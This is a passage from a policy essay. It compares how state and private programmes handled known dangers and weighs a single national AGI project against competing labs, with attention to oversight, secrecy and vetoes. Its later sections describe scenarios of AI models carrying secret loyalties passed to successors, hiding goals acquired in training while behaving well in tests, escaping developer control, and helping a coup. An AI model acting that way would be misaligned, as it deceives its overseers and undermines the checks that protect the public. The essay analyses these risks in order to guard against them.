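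Some of the reasons for the public sector's worse record would also change. A city water system may lack money for repairs, but a national AI project could have hundreds of billions of dollars, so it should be able to afford every test its staff can think of, if officials allow the time. But it would also have far more powerful political supporters than a water system. The federal government owned only 64 of the power plants and hospitals in Konisky and Teodoro's main sample, and none of them was central to a President's plan to win a race with China. Penalties would probably affect a national AI project even less than they affect a federal hospital.

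Air and water laws also set pollution limits and tell operators what to measure, so compliance records can show whether an operator obeys clear rules. Nobody has yet written a reliable rule for deciding whether a new kind of AI is safe enough to train, and compliance records don't measure how well an operator makes that decision. Such decisions are closer to the gaps in a contract that Hart and colleagues study, where the owner's goals matter most.

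For medium-sized harms, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's computers, a private laboratory that has to pay damages probably has more to fear than a public one. This difference shrinks as the damage grows, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Liability would do little to make either kind of owner more careful about the largest disasters.

An order to stop work may affect companies and government projects more equally than a fine would. A company loses revenue while its training is on hold, and a government project loses time against its rival, which its leaders would mind much more than being fined. But the order would be harder to enforce against a national project, because the inspector would have to defy the government that owns it instead of acting with the government's backing.

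## How past state and private programmes handled known dangers

Unlike compliance records, case histories sometimes show what an organisation does when someone inside it warns of a disaster. Inquiries and archives can reveal who knew of the danger, who could have said no, why others were in a hurry and what they did about the warning.

Four of the five cases in this section were state programmes: the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC); the US Navy's reactors; the space shuttle; and the Soviet biological weapons plant at Sverdlovsk. The fifth, Boeing's 737 MAX, was a private product whose maker did much of its own safety checking. In each case, experts understood the danger in advance, and enough evidence survives to reconstruct the main decisions.

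The cases can't show how often each kind of owner fails. Four of the five are well known because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the warnings that managers acted on, since those rarely lead to an inquiry. The choice of cases also affects the comparison. Replacing Sverdlovsk with the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, would make private owners look much worse.

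### Two dangers at Los Alamos

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the US bomb project, worried about this, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, recalls in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he didn't believe it "from the first minute".

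The scientists checked by comparing the rate at which fusion would add energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation would carry it away. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Where they lacked measurements, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. By December 1943 they had found that the losses were at least 60 times the gains, according to *The Trinity Test*, a history from the CDC, the US public health agency.

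In a 1946 paper, Teller and two colleagues also concluded that the reaction wouldn't spread, but they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental evidence. The scientists took the danger seriously, but the paper stayed secret until 1973, so nobody outside the project could check their answer.

They handled radioactive fallout from Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, much less carefully. Weeks before the test, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that radioactive dust might fall on nearby towns. They estimated that a person there could be exposed to about 22 roentgens of radiation within hours, 220 times the daily limit for workers.

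James Nolan, a project doctor, took a safety plan to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Nolan recalled years later that Groves asked whether he was a "Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper owner. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract reporters and expose the project (National Security Archive, 2024). He approved the plan only after a more senior doctor, Stafford Warren, intervened. The plan allowed evacuation if people were likely to receive a total of 60 to 100 roentgens, which was 600 to 1,000 times the daily limit.

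Groves also wanted a result before the Potsdam conference of Allied leaders in July 1945. He asked for a test on 14 July, the test team wanted the 17th, and they settled on the 16th. The project's meteorologist had preferred 18 to 21 July and expected thunderstorms on the 16th. Groves and the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, waited an hour and a half for better weather and then went ahead.

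That morning, monitors measured about 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon northeast of the site. Two days earlier, the doctors had set a safe limit of 15. The Army had soldiers, vehicles and supplies ready for an evacuation but never ordered one. It had also failed to notice the Ratliffs, an elderly couple who lived with their grandson about a mile from the highest readings. Los Alamos doctors later estimated that the family had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, 33 times the normal limit.

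Officials visited the Ratliffs at least seven times over the next two years under various pretexts and never told them the real reason. The CDC history concludes that pressure to keep the secret and avoid legal claims led to decisions that officials probably wouldn't have made at later tests. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's chief doctor, admitted decades later that some people had probably received too much radiation but couldn't prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

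Warren wrote privately that a steady wind would have caused "a high mortality". When a health worker in Roswell, New Mexico, wrote to him in 1947 about infant deaths after the test, his assistant replied that they could find "no pertinent data", according to testimony given to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). Officials had collected very little data, so finding none didn't show that the babies had died of something else. Congress left New Mexico out of its 1990 compensation law for people exposed to fallout and added it only in 2025.

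The same organisation handled both dangers, so ownership can't explain why it treated them differently. An ignited atmosphere would have killed the scientists and their families, whereas fallout mostly threatened ranchers who didn't know about the test. This fits the idea that people take more care when they bear the harm themselves. But checking the ignition theory took only calculation, while protecting the ranchers might have required delaying the test or revealing the secret, so how much each precaution disrupted the project may explain the difference just as well.

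### Hanford and the AEC's two jobs

The plutonium for the Trinity bomb came from Hanford, in Washington State. The government owned the site and set its production goals, while private contractors ran it, first DuPont and then General Electric.

Hanford's used reactor fuel contained iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Waiting 90 days before dissolving the fuel leaves only about 1/2,400 of the iodine, but in 1945 operators waited much less because the Army wanted plutonium quickly. Later studies estimated that Hanford released nearly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 by the end of 1947, compared with fewer than 20 curies released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant.

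Hanford's health staff measured the iodine on nearby plants, and the site gradually let the fuel cool for longer. So internal warnings had some effect, even though the people living downwind knew nothing about the danger.

In December 1949, after the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over Hanford from the Army, the site's operators deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in one night. The Air Force wanted to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. For this experiment, known as the Green Run, the operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, so it contained about 600 times as much radioactive iodine as fuel cooled for 90 days. Local people learned of the experiment in 1986, after the government released thousands of pages of records. It is still uncertain how much harm Hanford's iodine did, though a large federally funded study found no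 link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease.

The AEC also had a conflict of interest over civilian nuclear power, because a 1954 law required it both to promote the new industry and to regulate it. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that its rules for emergency cooling systems might not be strict enough. These doubts were awkward for the AEC because it was trying to persuade utilities to build reactors.

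Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated civilian reactors, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, handled research and weapons production. The civilian regulator therefore no longer had to promote what it regulated.

The split did little to improve safety at Hanford, because the agency that made plutonium still oversaw its own sites. Congress gave the weapons sites an independent watchdog, the advisory Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, only in 1988. The split also did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, where a private company operated the reactor under the new regulator. Separating the two jobs gives officials more freedom to refuse, but does not ensure that they notice the danger.

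### Naval reactors

The AEC also had a part in one of the safest nuclear programmes in the world. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from 1949 to 1982, holding posts in both the Navy and the AEC. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy says that its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident. This is the Navy's own claim about a secretive programme, but a serious radioactive release in a foreign port would have been hard to hide.

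After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied three organisations that manage high risk successfully, including the Navy's reactor programme. People usually credit its record to several practices:

- One office is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, so it can't blame another office for a fault.
- The director normally serves for eight years, under rules that President Reagan issued in 1982 and Congress later made law. A director who takes a shortcut is therefore likely to still be in charge when it causes trouble.
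- The programme has its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, who report directly to headquarters.
- Crews train on working reactors, and outside examiners regularly test them at sea.
- Staff have to report small problems. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers are supposed to look for the objections themselves.

The Navy was in a hurry too, since it was competing with the Soviet fleet. But it had strong reasons to be careful, because sailors live within metres of the reactor and a bad accident could have led other countries to close their ports to nuclear ships.

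These reasons weren't enough to prevent reactor accidents in the Soviet navy, whose crews lived just as close to their reactors. In 1961 the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant, and eight men died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during refuelling killed ten people near Vladivostok. Both navies belonged to governments and used similar technology, so Rickover's management probably explains more of the American safety record than government ownership does.

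The record has some flaws. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the USS *Hampton* had faked records of reactor water tests, and in 2014 it caught dozens of sailors cheating on exams at a nuclear training site. The claim also covers only reactor accidents, so it leaves out the loss of the USS *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed.

No outside regulator could veto Rickover's decisions, although the AEC's safety advisers reviewed his designs. Of the five cases, his is the best evidence that a state programme can police itself. But doing so took decades of stable management, a fairly narrow technology and one unusually demanding person, who set most of the standards.

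### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA to postpone the next day's launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. The forecast for launch time was 26°F, and the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F on any earlier flight. Cold stiffens rubber, so a ring might not move into place quickly enough to stop hot gas from escaping.

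NASA had known for years that an O-ring failure could destroy a shuttle. Hot gas had damaged some of the rings on earlier flights, and in July 1985 this damage led to a formal restriction on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall centre, then waived the restriction six times in a row. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the most senior shuttle managers did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

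Thiokol's engineers made their case by telephone that evening. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by their advice but wouldn't launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch. Mulloy objected that the shuttle had already flown 24 times under the existing rules, and that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April.

The 24 flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 38%. And none of those flights had launched in such cold weather.

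Thiokol's managers then discussed the matter privately for half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers kept arguing for a delay, and by their account no engineer spoke in favour of launching. The four managers approved the launch anyway. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

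Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening the company had tried to prove that they would fail. It couldn't have proved that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals didn't fail even on the day of the accident. A safety case, which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for an AGI project, puts the burden of proof back on those who want to go ahead.

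Thiokol could have refused to approve the launch, but it depended on NASA, the customer that wanted its approval. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate NASA. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, then decided not to tell the senior shuttle managers about the dispute. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion, an example of what the Commission called "The Silent Safety Program".

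NASA's safety work got worse after the Apollo years, even though the agency remained government-run. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes the extensive safety programme of the Apollo period and notes that safety professionals blamed complacency, politics and budget cuts for its decline.

NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, observes that the commission's account has dominated discussion of the Challenger accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers mostly followed the rules but came to accept a little more O-ring damage as normal after each safe return. If she is right, replacing a few managers wouldn't have fixed the problem.

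After the *Challenger* accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. But after *Columbia* was lost 17 years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note about it, but the next shift started the machinery before anyone replaced the filter. Alibek wasn't there, so his account is second-hand.

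The army knew what the plant made, but it didn't tell the city's doctors what their patients had inhaled. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the leak. Antibiotics taken before symptoms appear can usually prevent the disease, so an immediate warning would probably have saved lives.

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The KGB seized hospital records, but two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party leader in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

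No court, newspaper or independent inspector could challenge the army. The government also had a reason to lie, because the truth would have revealed that it was breaking a treaty it had signed banning biological weapons. A treaty banning superintelligence could create the same problem. A government that secretly broke it would have an extra reason to hide an accident, even if a warning could help other countries protect themselves.

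### Boeing checks its own aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing's European rival, Airbus, announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320 in 2010, and Boeing wanted to match it without designing a new aircraft. It promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need expensive simulator training, and agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if it broke that promise. On an order of 200 aircraft, the discount would have cost Boeing $200 million, so it had a strong reason to play down any new system.

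The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Some people at Boeing knew of the danger early. The House transportation committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2016 it gave MCAS about four times as much power to move the tail, but didn't make sure that the FAA's safety engineers understood the change. It also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

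After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the aircraft. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash followed in March. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the FAA did so two days later, after dozens of other countries had.

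The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than it would have spent on a second sensor and pilot training. Boeing's managers seem to have misjudged the risk, partly because the company rewarded people for keeping to the schedule.

### What varied with ownership

The table compares the main decisions.

| Case | Who knew | Who could say no | What pressed for speed | What they did |
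|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity fallout, 1945 | Project scientists and doctors | Groves and Oppenheimer | The war and the Potsdam conference | Set a high threshold and evacuated nobody |
| Hanford, 1944–49 | Managers and health staff | The Army, then the AEC | Demand for plutonium | Cooled fuel for longer, then released iodine deliberately |
| Naval reactors, from 1949 | Rickover's staff and contractors | The programme's director | Rivalry with the Soviet navy | Trained crews heavily and investigated small faults |
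| *Challenger*, 1986 | Thiokol engineers and Marshall managers | Thiokol and NASA | A crowded launch schedule | Overruled the engineers |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | The military | The military | Production of weapons | Lied about the cause |
| 737 MAX, 2011–19 | Some Boeing staff | Boeing and the FAA | Competition with Airbus | Played down the system and kept flying |

Every programme in the table was under pressure to move quickly, including the Navy's reactor programme, so a deadline doesn't make an accident inevitable. Deadlines seem to do the most damage when the people who want to meet them can also decide what counts as safe enough.

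Formal authority to stop a project often wasn't enough. Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch but feared upsetting its main customer, and the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but relied on Boeing for information. An effective veto requires someone who understands the danger and doesn't depend on the people who want to move quickly. The director of naval reactors comes closest to this. He was also responsible for delivering the reactors, so his independence came from his long term in office and his technical staff.

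Whether a programme was state or private made the most difference to its secrecy, but military involvement affected secrecy more than ownership did. Residents near Hanford waited 37 years to learn about the Green Run, and the Soviet Union and then Russia took 13 years to admit the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. NASA, a civilian government agency, launched *Challenger* in public, and the Rogers Commission published its report less than five months later. Boeing hid important facts from its regulator, but it couldn't classify its emails, and investigators obtained many of them within about a year of the second crash.

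A secret national AI project would probably be more like Hanford than NASA in how much outsiders could see. Its staff could report problems to each other, as Hanford's health experts did, but people outside couldn't judge whether managers had listened.

### Where AI differs

AI development attracted private capital before government money, and a frontier developer can refuse the government, as Anthropic did, much more freely than Thiokol could refuse NASA. But AI companies have close rivals, so the commercial pressures on them are more like those on Boeing than those on the Manhattan Project.

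Companies also sell AI widely, which helps outsiders find faults. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents in its own systems, whereas the Ratliffs had no way of measuring the fallout on their ranch. Outsiders lose this chance when a company or government uses a dangerous model only internally. But wide use can make a model harder to withdraw. Airlines had other aircraft to fly when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, but if thousands of hospitals and banks relied on one model, officials might hesitate to switch it off.

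AI models are easy to copy, so an accident could be much harder to contain than those in past programmes. Making plutonium took huge factories, and regulators knew where every 737 MAX was. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended by itself. If someone stole a model's weights and published them, no government could recall every copy.

Scientists understand AI less well than Bethe and Teller understood nuclear physics. The Manhattan Project could check whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere by comparing the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation to find out whether a new model will escape its developers' control.

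## Who could detect and stop abuse of a powerful project

Nobody can yet calculate whether a new AI system will stay under control, so people have to catch mistakes by watching the system and its developers. They have to catch deliberate abuse the same way. Forethought leans against a single Western AGI project mainly because it thinks such a project would concentrate power and leave few outsiders able to watch or stop it.

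The paper presents this view tentatively. It puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and says one way it could be wrong is that this estimate is too low, since a higher risk could outweigh the danger from concentrated power. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but add two percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 8%, the merger removes only 0.8 points and does more harm than good, but at 40% it removes 4 points and is worthwhile.

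### How one project gathers power

A rival lab has the expertise to notice when a model doesn't match its developer's claims, and a commercial reason to tell people. In June 2026, Amazon, which builds its own models, reportedly found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. A single project would have more resources than any company has now and no domestic rival to check its work.

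A single project would also have less reason to share its models. Competing companies have to sell good models quickly and cheaply, or lose customers. Forethought expects that without this pressure, everyone outside the project would get worse AI, and get it later. Journalists, opposition parties and state governments would then have weaker tools than the officials they were trying to hold to account.

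The project would probably also merge with the executive branch, because the President can pay much closer attention to one lab than to five. The lab would gain access to the state's money, intelligence and legal powers, and the government would lose some of the independence it needs to oversee the lab.

Careful design could limit all this. Forethought suggests letting many companies sell access to the project's models and forbidding the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies. But a government could reverse these policies. A project without rivals would lose very little if it stopped selling access to its best model, whereas a company would lose customers to its competitors. Forethought hasn't seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

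### Replacing the people who might refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Two of them also wrote Forethought's note on centralisation, so the two works are not independent.

A coup can succeed with few soldiers if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. Ten were enough in Ghana in 1981. Coups are rare in mature democracies largely because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Officials can also refuse orders. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency.

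Replacing staff with AI could remove this protection. Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If ten people and some AI systems could carry out the plan, the chance would fall to about 40%. If copies of a single model with a 5% chance of refusing did all the work, they would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that any of them refused would still be about 5%.

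A well-trained model could also be a better safeguard than people, because every copy might refuse to help with abuse. But Davidson and colleagues doubt that developers can easily specify when it should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the President may disagree about what is legal. A leader could also give the model false information, or try thousands of arguments on a private copy until one worked.

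The second risk the paper describes is a secret loyalty, which makes a model appear to serve its users while it works for someone else. Once AI systems do most AI research, the head of a lab could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, the director of a national project does this because he fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. The military later buys robots designed by his systems, and he uses the robots to surround the White House.

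Auditors might catch a secret loyalty if they had enough access. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. A single project could make such audits much harder, since there might be no outside group with the skill to do them.

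All of this depends on AI far more capable than today's, and on governments and armies relying on it. Davidson doesn't think anyone at a leading AI company is explicitly planning a coup, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He worries more that people who want influence will gradually gain the means to take over.

### A chief executive nobody elected

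Private development of AI carries a similar danger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a privately built AGI will by default obey either the company's chief executive or its board and shareholders. If it obeys the chief executive, one person could end up with the power of a government. If it obeys the board and shareholders, the chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with the largest shareholders or ignore them. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a President.

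Boards can struggle to control chief executives even now. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days with a mostly new board. Altman still needed his staff, but a chief executive whose AI systems did the research could ignore both the employees and the directors.

A company might become more powerful than the state without breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues consider a monopoly that keeps growing faster than the rest of the economy until it controls most of the country's resources. Suppose a company produces 2% of national output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. It would produce half of all output after about ten years, or after about six if it doubled every year.

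Competition law may be too slow to prevent this. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and didn't get a decision on remedies until September 2025. A company growing by 50% a year would become more than seven times larger in that time. US law also allows a monopoly unless the company gained or kept it through anti-competitive behaviour, and a very rich company can lobby against new laws.

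Forethought suggests forcing the leading developer to sell older models to its rivals, including any trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If the leader's best model used ten times more of it each year, rivals would be at most about a year behind. But more companies would then hold powerful weights that a spy could steal.

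*The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's Glasswing programme already gives a small coalition exclusive access to capabilities that could help with a coup. This seems overstated, since Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend giving powerful hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems. They also recommend that several parties monitor how those people use the tools. Such monitoring matters just as much when a company has chosen them with good intentions.

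AI that is openly loyal to one person is more dangerous in the hands of a President than a chief executive, because a President already commands an army. A chief executive is better placed to create secretly loyal AI, because the company trains the models. A national project would combine both kinds of power. But a private monopoly, like a single national project, would have no rivals to expose abuse, so much of Forethought's argument against a single project applies to a private monopoly too.

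### Which checks would remain

The table compares who could detect or stop abuse. The last column shows what outsiders would lose if the government classified the work. The government can also classify work that a private company does for the military.

| Check | Several companies | One national project | Project shared by several states | What classification would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can hear lawsuits and demand documents | Can hear some cases, but immunity blocks many | Depends on the treaty | Evidence, and sometimes the whole case |
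| Legislature | Can question executives and pass laws | Can also cut the budget | Each parliament controls its own country's payments | Most members' access, leaving a few with briefings |
| Press | Can talk to staff, customers and rivals | Can talk to staff and request records | Has sources in several countries | Most sources, who would risk prison |
| Whistleblowers | Can often go public, with patchy legal protection | Can use official channels or go public | Rules differ between members | The right to go public |
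| Shareholders | Can sue, sell or vote, unless founders control the votes | None, if the state owns it | Member states vote, but private investors may not | Most knowledge of unreleased work |
| Rivals | Can test products and hire former staff | None at home | Few or none among members | The chance to examine secret models |
| Staff | Can refuse, or move to a rival | Can refuse, but have fewer places to go | Can also appeal to their own governments | Freedom to ask outsiders for advice |
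| Foreign governments | Can regulate sales in their own markets | Can protest or withhold supplies | Members can vote and inspect | Non-members' information, and perhaps some members' |

The checks also depend on each other. A court needs a case, which often starts with a press report, and that report may have started with a worried employee. Classification can keep the employee from talking to the press, so the courts and Congress may not learn of the abuse even if they keep all their formal powers.

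Speed could also weaken the checks on a powerful project. Rose Hadshar, quoted in an article by Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks developed over centuries for people will automatically work on a huge, very fast AI workforce. An automated lab might build several generations of models in the months Congress could take to arrange a hearing.

### Whistleblowing and classification

An employee at a private lab can take evidence of danger to a regulator or a newspaper, though this can be costly. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the shares of former staff who criticised it, although the company said it had never done so. California's SB 53 now protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but a state would find it hard to enforce such a law against a federal project.

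Someone who gave classified information to a reporter could go to prison. The legal route is usually to tell one of the intelligence committees in Congress or an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. This can work, but it gives a lot of control to people the complaint might embarrass. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained through the official channel about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence kept it from Congress for weeks. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in one evening in January 2025.

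Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent panel and other safety features that would help staff raise concerns inside a national project. These would help much less if the person running the project were also the one abusing it. Her proposal that Congress grant the board powers is more useful in that case, provided the President can't dismiss board members at will.

US rules forbid officials from classifying information just to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But officials are the first to judge whether they are following these rules, and outsiders can rarely check. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians sued. The government refused to show the accident report even to the judge, and the Supreme Court sided with the government in 1953. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and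 contained little or nothing about the secret equipment.

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing sensitive information with a wider group that includes independent auditors and legislators from every major party. They also suggest training AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could partly replace the human whistleblowers lost to automation. However, the systems might raise false alarms, and whoever controls their training could remove the feature.

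### A veto for both company and government

Bostrom thinks private development under government oversight could create a "dual veto". In a national project, a dangerous plan needs only the government's approval. If a company does the work, the government can forbid the plan and the company can refuse to carry it out. If each would independently approve a reckless plan half the time, the plan would go ahead in 25% of cases instead of 50%. Davidson and colleagues also want contracts that let both sides veto especially dangerous projects, and consider contracts a fairly practical way to share influence.

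This protection disappears if the government can make the company agree. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company can refuse and survive, but the Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, since each company can veto only the use of its own model. If there were only one lab, its refusal would stop the plan, which would give the government a much stronger reason to seize the company.

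Bostrom proposes making seizure difficult. The company could keep some data centres abroad and design its American ones to run only while they receive regular signed messages from other countries. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four of them, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down. The arrangement might discourage a takeover, but it is hard to imagine a US government allowing it for a technology it considered vital to defence.

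Companies also have a weaker veto over how the government uses models it already has. Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, for example. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that the 30-day review gives parts of the US government early access to frontier models in areas where oversight is already very limited. It adds that companies aren't well placed to police how officials use the models. Inspectors or judges with security clearances would have to do that.

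The government's veto can also fail if the company captures its overseers. Bostrom notes that defence contractors protect themselves from expropriation by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. An AI company could use the same methods to avoid safety rules. He also wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will defend the company's independence. But a senator with $1 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a safety order cut the price by 20%. Elite share ownership could therefore protect the company from a reckless government but also make a careful government less willing to block it.

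Vetoes held by the President and the company's chief executive don't prevent abuse if the two want the same thing. For example, a President might offer to protect a company from its competitors in return for AI systems loyal to the President. Someone outside the deal, such as a court, Congress or the company's staff, would have to stop it.

### One project that only pretrains

Forethought's other idea keeps a single project but limits its job to pretraining models and testing their safety. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and sell access. Only the project could scale up pretraining, so the companies would no longer race each other at that stage. They would still compete to serve customers, so the project couldn't charge monopoly prices or decide alone what people used AI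 for.

The line between the project's work and the companies' may be in the wrong place, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, had contributed to their incidents in 2026. If the companies did this later training, they could make a model dangerous after it had passed the project's tests, and competition could push them to do so. The project would need to test their versions too, or limit how much training they could add.

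A small delay in sharing models could also create a large gap in power. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40% chance of three years' normal progress within four months. At that pace, companies that received each model four months late would be using models as far behind the project's as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. Their models would also all come from one source. If the original model had a secret loyalty, the loyalty might survive fine-tuning, in which case all five companies would be selling versions of the same compromised system.

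A government could easily pressure companies in this arrangement by giving the next model late, or never, to those that criticised the project or refused military work. Fixed rules on who gets access, enforced by a court, would help, and so would giving companies enough of the training data to audit what they received. But no private company could veto what the project trained.

Capture by one company is less likely, because the others would object if it got special treatment. But they would all want better models sooner, so they might lobby together for shorter safety tests. Officials who hoped to work for them later would have a reason to agree.

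The double veto looks stronger against a reckless government, since a company can at least refuse to train a model. The pretraining project is better protected against a single company becoming too powerful. Either would work better with inspectors independent of both the companies and the President.

### Mistakes that outsiders can't see

Secrecy is a safety problem even when nobody wants to abuse the project. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. A small team under time pressure can share a mistaken assumption for a long time if no outsider can question it.

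Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and any competent group examining it has a 20% chance of finding the flaw each month. One group would take five months on average, while five groups working independently would take about a month and a half. If the project used each model to help build the next one every three months, a flaw that lasted five months would probably affect at least one successor. In practice the groups would miss some of the same things, so adding groups would help less than this calculation suggests.

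Audits for secret loyalties could also help find goals that an AI system develops on its own in training and hides. Davidson and colleagues compare the two problems. In both, the model behaves well in tests while pursuing something else. An outside team with access to the training data might catch either, whereas a project that kept such teams out would have to trust its own staff and the AI systems that helped them.

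Secrecy has benefits, because a thief could use stolen weights and other countries could copy training methods. But it may shut out overseers without stopping spies. The Manhattan Project hid its work from almost all of Congress while Soviet spies inside it sent reports to Moscow. A lab can guard its weights and methods and still tell outsiders how often its models disobeyed instructions in testing. It would have to keep some results secret for a while, such as a method for getting past a safeguard that engineers hadn't yet fixed.
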